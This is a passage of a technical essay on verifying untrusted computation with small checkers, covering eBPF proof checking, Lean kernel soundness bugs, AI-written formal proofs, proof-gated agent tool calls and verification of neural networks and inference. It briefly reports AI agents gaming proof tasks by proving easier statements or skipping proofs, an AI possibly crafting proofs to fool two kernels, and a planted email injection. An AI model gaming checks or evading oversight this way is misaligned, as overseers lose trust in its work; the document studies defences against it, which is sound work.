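Nelson and colleagues proposed freezing the verifier and having applications supply proofs. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs turned out to be very large and the project ended. Hao Sun and Zhendong Su's *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025) describes a more limited system, BCF, which keeps the verifier and requests a proof only when the verifier would otherwise reject a program.

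The patch letter *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) describes what happens when a check fails. The kernel goes back along the path to the instructions that affected the failed check and records exact formulas for their results instead of ranges. It then forms the condition under which the program would take this path and break the rule. An SMT solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that this condition can never be true. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is valid, continues its analysis with the new information.

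For the 800-byte buffer, the condition is essentially

$$0 \le u \le 800 \;\wedge\; u + (800 - u) > 800$$

The two u's in the second part cancel, which leaves the false statement 800 > 800. The full proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes, mainly because it also handles conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

The solvers that find such proofs have more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel doesn't have to trust them because it relies on a checker of about 5,000 lines. The proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker validated the largest in about three seconds or less.

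With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs that the verifier had previously refused. Sun selected the 512 from 1,588 compiled files, many built from the same source code, by removing files that led the verifier through the same analysis. Starovoitov (2025), who helps maintain eBPF, had looked through many of the failures in the full set and replied that lots of them were similar. The 79% may therefore depend heavily on a few common patterns.

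### Errors in the proof checker

A small checker can still be wrong. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe BCF's checker formally, they found 13 errors in it: six faulty proof rules, four missing checks, two memory errors, and one error that made the checker accept certain steps without examining them. In one set of 361 program files, that last error left 7.2% of all proof steps unchecked. The researchers showed that the kernel would accept forged proofs.

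One of the faulty rules compared two products in a way that is correct for whole numbers but not for numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 64 × 2 is −128. A single false conclusion like this can be used to "prove" any statement.

Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the condition is impossible. They also proved that Keel's C code matches this verified design and doesn't misuse memory. The C code has about 6,600 lines, and the proof that it matches the design has 52,398 lines. AI tools helped write both, but Lean checked every proof.

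Keel also guarantees that checking time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. A short proof can refer to the same expression many times, and a poorly designed checker might work through an exponential number of copies. Keel limits the time and memory it uses to a fixed amount per byte of input, and rejects any proof that exceeds those limits. In the kernel, it was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall, and both accepted the same 1,226 of the 1,588 files.

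The verifier that writes the condition is still part of the trusted base, as are the C compiler and the description of how the kernel behaves. If the verifier wrongly approves an access without requiring a proof, Keel has nothing to check.

A project presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) instead restricts the proofs. Its checker accepts only a fixed set of reasoning steps designed for eBPF and limits how much work a proof can require. An early prototype can handle a useful subset of programs.

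### AI-written programs with proofs

Proof-carrying code leaves the hardest work to the producer, and language models can now do much of it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports results on a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, for which a model must write the code and any proof the language requires. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks (Verus is a verification tool for Rust) and 27% of the Lean tasks. On a separate benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% but completed the proof for 4.9%.

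These figures come from 2025 models, and newer agents do much better. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent could try each proof up to thirty times, with feedback from a proof checker after every failure, and it proved every statement the researchers had chosen. Most of these tasks also require a proof that the code does its job correctly, while a host only needs a proof that the code does no harm.

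The differences between languages partly reflect how much software the host has to trust. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an SMT solver and rely on its answer. In Lean, the model has to supply a proof that Lean's kernel accepts, which is harder for the model but leaves the host with less software to trust.

An agent can also cheat by proving an easier statement than the one it was given, or by using a command that skips the proof. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) therefore compares the finished statement with a stored copy of the original and rejects proofs that contain forbidden commands. Necula and Lee's host generates the formula itself, which prevents the first kind of cheating.

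*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's individual tool calls. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent under a contract with three rules: the agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Before each call, a program called the Airlock uses the contract and a formal description of the tools to write down what the agent must prove. The agent supplies a Lean proof, and the Airlock makes the call only if the proof is valid.

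For example, the agent can book a room for 900 euros by proving that the total will stay within the budget, whatever the booking service replies. If someone plants an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, the statement the agent would have to prove is false, so it can't prove it. A rule engine has to determine without a proof whether an action is allowed, so its rules must be simple enough for it to decide. The Airlock only checks proofs, so a contract can contain any rule that people can state precisely.

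Rating the hotel still requires a judgement about quality. The family and the agency agree in advance on a language model and a prompt, and treat the resulting rating as true. A valid proof therefore shows that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. The proof's guarantee also depends on the Airlock's software and on an accurate description of what each tool does.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, use proofs in a less demanding way. Their system, from Amazon, lets an agent write new tools for itself as Lean programs. Any operation that uses files or the network requires a token, which the system issues only for permissions the agent already has. A program must declare in its type, a formal description of its inputs and outputs, which tokens it needs. Lean's type checker then rejects any program that attempts a network call without a network token.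 The agent needs no separate proof, because passing the type check serves as one. (Necula and Lee's checker was also a type checker.)

Eisenach and colleagues proved that a new tool can directly use only operations on an approved list. They did not prove that an agent can't forge a token, and they rely on the process that builds the software to prevent forgery. The type check also doesn't control how a program uses the permissions it has. If an agent may both read a customer list and send data to an outside server, a program that does both can pass the check.

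## Checking proofs written by AI and proofs about neural networks

Tether, Keel and the Airlock depend on the proof assistant Lean to check their proofs. Most of the code in a proof assistant searches for proofs or fills in steps that the author left out. None of that code has to be correct, because only the kernel, a much smaller part, can accept a theorem. A host that receives proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way.

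### What the kernel checks

In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel's most common step is to check that such a function receives the right kind of input:

$$\frac{f : A \to B \qquad a : A}{f(a) : B}$$

Suppose a proves A, f proves that A implies B, and g proves that B implies C. If someone offers g(f(a)) as a proof of C, the kernel checks that f(a) proves B, which is the input g requires, and that the result proves C. It would reject f(g(a)), because g requires a proof of B and a is a proof of A.

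The kernel also unfolds definitions and calculates, for example to check that 2 + 2 equals 4. When an author defines a new type, the kernel checks that the definition is well formed. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Three are standard: the axiom of choice, a rule that statements that imply each other are equal, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. If the author skipped a step with the command "sorry", the list includes an extra axiom.

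These axioms are slightly stronger than ZFC, the set theory usually used as the foundation of mathematics. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that Lean can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ZFC plus one assumption, that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set.

In a February 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the mathematician Floris van Doorn tentatively put the kernel's size at about 20,000 lines, and believed that its developers had not tried to make it as small as possible. At that size, it would be about four times as large as BCF's proof checker, but less than a tenth as large as the operating system that Anderson's panel considered too large to analyse.

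Lean's kernel is also not a less expressive checker in the strict sense. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that no procedure can always decide whether two Lean expressions are equal by definition. The kernel may fail to decide some inputs, so users have to treat a proof that takes too long to check as failed.

### Errors in the kernel

In July 2026 people found two errors in the kernel, either of which could make it accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit that error only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where easier attacks were already possible.

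The other error was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof had no skipped steps and the kernel accepted it, but it was invalid.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the fault to how the kernel handled types that contain lists or other structures built from the type itself, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. If such a definition included a parameter that its contents never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it. An attacker could hide a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, and his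 colleagues had a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the exploit.

The false proof had also passed a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. Nanoda did check the dropped parameter, but Kumar used a week-old version with a different error, which its developers had just fixed. That version accepted the hidden expression. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's error. An AI system that can read the code of both checkers can look for a proof that fools both, so their failures may not be independent.

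Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that a second checker is worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to find more errors in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. These were deliberate attacks, but oversight of a capable AI system has to allow for those.

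Paulson also thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle, programs can create theorems only by calling a small set of basic inference rules. Code outside the kernel uses these rules to build more complicated constructions, including the kind of type that caused the Collatz error. A mistake in that code can make a construction fail, but it can't produce a false theorem.

Lean's developers have instead added more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that now checks a project with the official kernel and four others. The times below are estimates of the processor time each kernel needs to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library of about 2.5 million lines. They come from the Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers.

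| Kernel | Written in | What people have proved about it | Minutes for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | nothing | 33.7 |
| nanoda | Rust | nothing | 16.0 |
| lean4lean | Lean | proof unfinished | 40.3 |
| con-leche | Lean | it accepts no contradictions | 17.0 |
| con-ron | Rust | it follows con-leche's method | 9.6 |

Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so the new kernel still depends to some extent on the old one. Lean's compiler could also introduce errors. Con-ron reduces that risk because the Rust compiler is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

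Checkers need different designs because similar ones can share errors. Lean4lean follows the official kernel closely and had the same Collatz error. Its unfinished proof did not yet cover the faulty part, though de Moura expects that finishing it would have exposed the problem. Testing is less likely to expose such errors because, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out, they tend to lie where the developer did not think anything could go wrong and so wrote no test. The Kernel Arena now collects known tricks, including the Collatz one. In a round still open in late 2026, the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one.

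### AI proofs in 2026

Mathematics now has the clearest case of a fairly simple program checking the work of a far more capable system. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean the next day, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced it on October 26. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. People did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025. Lean's kernel contains nothing specific to waves or needles, and it checks this proof with the same rules it uses for g(f(a)).

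The length of a proof is also no longer much of an obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, which many AI agents had produced in 11 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that by November the same work took 30 hours. The company Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and says that it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

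The exotic four-dimensional spheres of December 2026 show exactly what a kernel's verdict covers. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions concerns spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, S⁴, continuously. It predicts that each of them also matches S⁴ smoothly. The difference is easiest to see with a function such as y = x³, which is smooth and has a continuous inverse, but the inverse has a vertical tangent at zero and so is not smooth there. One failed match proves nothing, because another might succeed. To disprove the conjecture, someone has to find a space M for which every possible smooth match fails:

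$$\exists M:\ M \cong_{\text{cont}} S^4 \;\wedge\; M \not\cong_{\text{smooth}} S^4$$

In six papers, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the Lean proof establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem does not include the papers' further result that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. The Lean proof also doesn't cover every argument in the papers. The lead paper uses Khovanov homology, a method for distinguishing knots, to tell the spheres apart, while the Lean proof counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. Morrison, who helped develop the tools behind the Khovanov homology argument, has started a project to formalize that argument in Lean too (*The smooth 4d Poincaré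 conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026).

### Whether the statement means what people think

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the right one. For the exotic sphere, this means reading the definitions of "smooth", "continuous" and "four-dimensional sphere" that the statement depends on. Definitions used only inside the proof don't need checking, because a mistake in one can't change the statement the kernel accepted. People can therefore trust a proof of 13 million lines that nobody has read. Fermat's Last Theorem itself takes one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

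Even a one-line specification can be wrong. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because the result has to be a natural number. If a designer uses natural numbers and writes the assistant's daily cap as "the cap minus the day's total is never negative", every total satisfies it. An assistant that spends 1,500 dollars against a cap of 1,000 meets this specification, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does.

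*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found many such mismatches by comparing the Lean and ordinary-language versions of 488 competition problems that AI developers had used for years to test their systems. The versions differed for more than half of the problems, and some Lean versions were easier than the originals.

AI systems now write many of the formal statements as well as the proofs. A project at Meta claimed in May 2026 to have formalised 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the result was full of errors. In October, OpenAI released a large set of results on open problems, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count 372 problems in *On mass-produced math* (2026) and report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched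 the original problems.

A person can check a statement and still be wrong about what a Lean proof supports. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 of the site's descriptions overstated what the files proved.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a related problem with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof, so readers can't use the Lean proof as evidence that the written argument is correct. This mismatch doesn't make the Lean theorem false. If the theorem is stated correctly, any valid proof of it will do, and an AI system may replace a faulty argument with a better one while translating it.

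They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of every mathematical text, and that the problem is harder than the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out only a method that works for every text. Mathematicians can still examine one statement at a time. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) treats this as a separate task from running the kernel.

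### Proofs about a neural network

A proof about a theorem or a program says nothing about the AI system that wrote it. Neural network verification tries to prove something about the network itself, usually that its outputs stay within a bound for every input in some region. If f is the network, X the region and c the bound, the statement is

$$\forall x \in X:\ f(x) \le c$$

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks for an experimental system, ACAS Xu, that warns aircraft of possible collisions. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres. One property they checked was that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A proof of this property covers every such situation, not only those sampled in testing.

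The networks consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two such neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method tracks a range for each value. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that y lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. Like the eBPF verifier with its 800-byte buffer, this method doesn't track how the two values depend on each other. They can't both be positive, so splitting the problem into two cases proves the bound. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is at most 1.

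The network is linear within each case, so standard methods can check each case quickly, but there are often too many cases to check one by one. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by computing the range of values each neuron can take in the region, which shows that many neurons are always positive or always zero. They split the other neurons into separate cases only when necessary.

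No known method avoids the difficulty in every case. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input breaks such a property is NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone supplies the input, but that finding one is as hard as any problem with this feature. (Sälzer and Lange later repaired some flaws in the proof and showed that one layer of neurons is enough.)

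The proof turns a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses true at the same time, each of which joins three conditions with "or". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "p or not q or r" becomes

$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - p - (1-q) - r\bigr)$$

This is 0 if all three conditions are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds the results for all m clauses, so the total reaches m only if every clause is true. A few more neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that could always tell whether inputs of 0 and 1 can make the total reach m would therefore solve 3-SAT.

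Until October 2026, many computer scientists also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced on October 26 that the hypothesis is false. Faster verifiers may follow, but disproving the hypothesis doesn't by itself give a polynomial-time method.

### Proofs that a small checker can replay

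A verifier is a large program with many shortcuts, and it can make mistakes. If it finds an input that breaks the property, anyone can confirm this by running the network on it, but users need other evidence when the verifier reports that no such input exists. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for a verifier called Marabou to record its reasoning as a tree of cases. Each branch ends in a set of linear inequalities that can't all be true and a list of multipliers that shows why.

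In the small network, one branch assumes that x is at least 0 and, for contradiction, that y is at least 1.5. It contains these facts:

$$y = x, \qquad x \le 1, \qquad y \ge 1.5$$

Adding them with multipliers of 1 gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker is given the multipliers, so it only has to multiply and add to confirm that each branch ends in a contradiction, and to check that the branches cover every case. On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, with little extra work.

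These proofs can be enormous because the tree may need branches for a huge number of combinations of neurons. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system.

Rounding is another problem, because verifiers usually calculate with a limited number of digits and small errors can add up. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed inputs that fooled networks after a verifier had "proved" that no such inputs existed. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs that uses exact arithmetic, and proved that its method is correct. But the network also rounds when it runs, so a proof about exact numbers may not exactly describe the deployed system.

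### How far this is from a language model

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters. Much larger networks appear in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. The 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A typical task is to prove that a network's classification of one picture stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. Limiting the proof to pictures very close to the original makes large networks manageable, because most neurons stay on the same side of zero for all of those pictures.

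Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 75 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Language models also multiply computed values by one another, which makes tight bounds harder to obtain than in networks that use only ReLU neurons. An agent runs its network again for each new piece of text, so we can infer little about what the agent will eventually do from a bound on a single run.

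Size is one obstacle, and stating the property to be proved is another. The ACAS Xu property is easy to state because the inputs are distances, speeds and angles. A language model's inputs are texts, and no one can use inequalities to describe the set of texts that ask for help with a crime. A verifier could prove that changing a few numbers inside the model leaves its next word the same, but it can't prove that the model never helps a criminal until someone writes that rule as a formula.

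## Checking a computation without repeating it

A customer who rents a language model needs evidence that the server ran the promised model on a particular prompt. This is narrower than what neural network verifiers try to prove, which is how a network would behave on every input in some region. The customer could get this evidence by running the model again, but customers who can do that have little need to rent it. Checking can take far less work than repeating the computation if the checker may use randomness and ask the server unpredictable questions.

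### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a server returns an n by n matrix C and claims that it is the product of A and B. In a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, the checker draws a vector ω of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

$$A(B\omega) = C\omega$$

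A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2. If the product is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Switching entry j of ω from 0 to 1 while keeping the other entries fixed changes entry i of Dω, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Over k rounds, each with a fresh random vector, a wrong product passes every time with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

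Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give an example in which a fault swaps the columns of the product:

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 5 \\ 6 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

A test that compares row and column sums misses this fault because the sums all match. In Freivalds' test, the vector (1, 0) exposes the fault by comparing the first columns, (5, 7) and (6, 6), which differ. The vector (0, 1) also exposes it, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't, so a random choice among the four misses the fault with probability exactly one half. A server that knew the checker would use (1, 1) could swap the columns without being caught, so the checker must keep the vector secret until it has received C.

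Recomputing the product of two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes about 2 trillion operations, because each of the 100 million entries needs 10,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions. Each round of Freivalds' test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, at 200 million operations each. Twenty rounds take about 12 billion operations, 0.6% as many, and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times.

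Drawing the random numbers from a larger set makes the test stronger. *Maverick* (2026) gives the bound for a finite field, such as the whole numbers below a prime p with arithmetic that wraps around at p. One round then misses an error with probability at most 1/p. If p is about 2 billion, a single round is less likely to miss an error than thirty rounds with zeros and ones. The test saves no work when the server multiplies a matrix by just one vector, since the check takes as much work as the product. A model that writes one word at a time for one user does mostly this kind of multiplication. But once the reply is complete, the checker can combine the vectors for all the words in the reply into one matrix and check them together.

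### The trouble with rounding

Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The two sides of Freivalds' equation involve different sequences of additions, so even an honest server's product may fail an exact comparison. The checker therefore has to accept small differences, which means a dishonest server can introduce small errors without being caught.

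Ji and colleagues measure how much room. They draw the entries of ω from a normal distribution, and show that a wrong product passes with probability at most

$$2\,\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma) - 1$$

where ε is the tolerance, σ reflects the size of the error in the product, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ is a hundred times the tolerance, the error passes less than 1% of the time. If σ equals the tolerance, the bound is 68%.

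A tiny numerical difference can change one word of a language model's output, and every later word depends on that one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran a Qwen 3 model 1,000 times on the same input. The model always picked the word it rated most likely, but it still produced 80 different outputs. Designers of inference checks therefore either replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers or accept a statistical answer.

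### Spot checks

A checker can also recompute a random sample of the steps. If a share f of the steps is false, s independent samples include at least one false step with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^s$$

If 1% of the steps are false, checking 500 random steps catches the server about 99.3% of the time, whether the computation has a hundred thousand steps or a hundred billion. If only one step in a million is false, the same check finds a false step about once in 2,000 attempts, and one false step may be enough to change the final answer. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a server that cuts corners throughout a computation, but they will usually miss one that tampers with a single decision.

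The server must also commit to its record before it learns which steps the checker will examine. It can do this with a Merkle tree, which combines short digital fingerprints of all the values in pairs until one fingerprint remains. The server first sends the checker this final fingerprint. It can later reveal any single value along with the few other fingerprints the checker needs to recompute the final one. If the server substitutes another value, the result won't match.

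*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies this to neural networks. The server commits to all the values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values on one path through the network, which the checker examines in about 12 milliseconds. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because it assumes that the values on these paths differ measurably between an honest run and a dishonest one.

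### The sum-check protocol

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to catch a single false step in a computation. Their sum-check protocol uses polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at nearly every point, so the checker can detect one false term at almost any point it picks.

The server, or prover, claims that H is the sum of a polynomial g over every way of setting its n variables to 0 or 1:

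$$H = \sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

With 40 variables this sum has about a trillion terms, but the protocol takes only 40 short rounds. Two variables are enough to show how it works. Let g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2y. The four terms are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the sum is 9. Suppose the server returns 10 instead.

1. The checker asks for the polynomial in x that remains after adding up over y. The true one is 5x + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To support its claim, the server sends 6x + 2, whose values add up to 10.
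2. The checker draws a random number for x, say 7. The server's polynomial gives 44, so the server must now defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) is 44. The true value is 37.
3. The checker asks for g(7, y) as a polynomial in y. The true one is 23y + 7, and the server sends 30y + 7, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 44.
4. The checker draws 4 for y. The server's polynomial gives 127. The checker works out g(7, 4) itself, gets 99, and rejects the claim.

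The server can avoid detection only if the checker picks a random number at which the server's false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the checker draws its numbers from a finite field F, and g has degree at most d in each variable, the chance that the server avoids detection is at most nd/|F|. In the example, with a field of about 2 billion numbers, this bound is about one in a billion.

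In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sum-check to verify whole computations. Their protocol arranges the computation as a circuit in layers, in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The value of gate z in layer i is then a sum over all pairs of gates in the next layer down:

$$V_i(z) = \sum_{a,b} \Bigl[ add_i(z,a,b)\bigl(V_{i+1}(a) + V_{i+1}(b)\bigr) + mult_i(z,a,b)\,V_{i+1}(a)\,V_{i+1}(b) \Bigr]$$

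Here addᵢ(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of gates a and b, and 0 otherwise, and multᵢ works the same way for multiplication. The protocol extends these functions to polynomials, so sum-check applies. Sum-check turns a claim about layer i into claims about two points of layer i + 1, and a further step merges those into one claim. The server and the checker work down from the output to the input, which the checker already has.

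The checker's work grows with the number of layers and the size of the input, but barely with the width of the layers. The method therefore saves the most work on wide, shallow circuits. The wiring must also be regular enough for the checker to evaluate addᵢ and multᵢ quickly. The 2014 paper *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* states that this protocol and a later version by Justin Thaler may increase the server's running time by a logarithmic or constant factor.

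### What interactive proofs reach in theory

An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover with unlimited computing power and a checker whose time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. With high probability, the checker must accept true claims and must reject false ones no matter what the prover does. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has such a proof (*State of the Art Report* on verified computation, 2023). The converse also holds, so IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE.

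Ray asks whether a set of rules with rising counters ever forbids anything. This question is in PSPACE, so a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer. The same is true of the claim that no input to a neural network violates a given property. Every true claim of this kind has an interactive proof, though some probably have no short written one. The theorem doesn't reduce the computation the prover needs to find the answer.

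### Checkers with a fixed amount of memory

Even a finite automaton can check a much stronger prover if it can toss coins and hide the results. Condon's *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* illustrates this with a protocol by Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer for palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. An ordinary finite automaton can't recognise palindromes of every length, because it would have to store the first half of the string.

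In the protocol, the prover repeatedly sends a copy of the input. Each time, the checker secretly tosses a coin. On heads it compares the copy with the input read from left to right, and on tails with the input read from right to left. If the input is "aab", any string the prover sends differs from at least one of "aab" and "baa", so each round exposes the false claim that the input is a palindrome with probability at least 1/2. A prover that could see the coin would send whichever string passes. With public coins, no finite-state checker can verify palindromes.

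Dwork and Stockmeyer proved in 1992 that a finite-state checker with private coins can verify the answer to any problem a computer can solve in time 2ᴼ⁽ⁿ⁾ for inputs of length n. The checker halts with high probability on every input, but the conversation may take doubly exponential time. For n = 10, the number 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

A checker can verify much more if it doesn't have to halt when a claim is false. *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (Condon and Lipton, 2005; result first published in 1989) proves that such a checker can verify any claim that some program would eventually confirm, including the claim that a given program halts. The prover repeatedly sends the complete record of a run on a machine with two counters, like the one in Ray's undecidability proof. The checker must check that each counter value follows from the one before, even though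 the values can be too large for it to store.

The checker can use a contest based on coin tosses to test whether two counts are equal. Suppose the prover sends i copies of the letter a, then j copies of the letter b. One player, "double", wins if a series of 2i tosses or a separate series of 2j tosses comes up all heads. The other player, "sum", gets two separate series of i + j tosses and wins if either comes up all heads. For each series, the checker has to remember only whether every toss so far was heads. If i and j are equal, the players have equal chances. If they differ, double has the advantage because the shorter of its two series is shorter than both of sum's.

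The checker also rejects immediately if i and j leave different remainders when divided by a fixed number, say 10. If it continues and i and j differ, they therefore differ by at least 10. If i is 3 and j is 13, double has at least a 1 in 64 chance of winning each contest, and sum has at most a 1 in 32,768 chance. The checker rejects if double wins a set number of contests before sum wins any.

This doesn't contradict the undecidability of halting, because a dishonest prover can keep the checker running forever. An operator could set a deadline and reject any claim the checker hasn't accepted by then. The checker would rarely accept a false claim, but it would reject true claims whose proofs take too long.

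More recent work concerns how few resources such a checker needs. Say and Yakaryılmaz (2011), in *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness*, show that with a fixed number of private coin tosses, a finite-state checker can verify exactly the problems in NL, a class that includes finding a route through a network of one-way roads. With the same number of public tosses, it can verify only what a finite automaton could recognise alone. Gezer and Say (2025), in *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers*, show that finite-state checkers can verify, in polynomial time, every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. But these checkers can't enforce a worst-case time limit on themselves if that limit grows faster than the length of the input.

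### Proofs that a particular model wrote a reply

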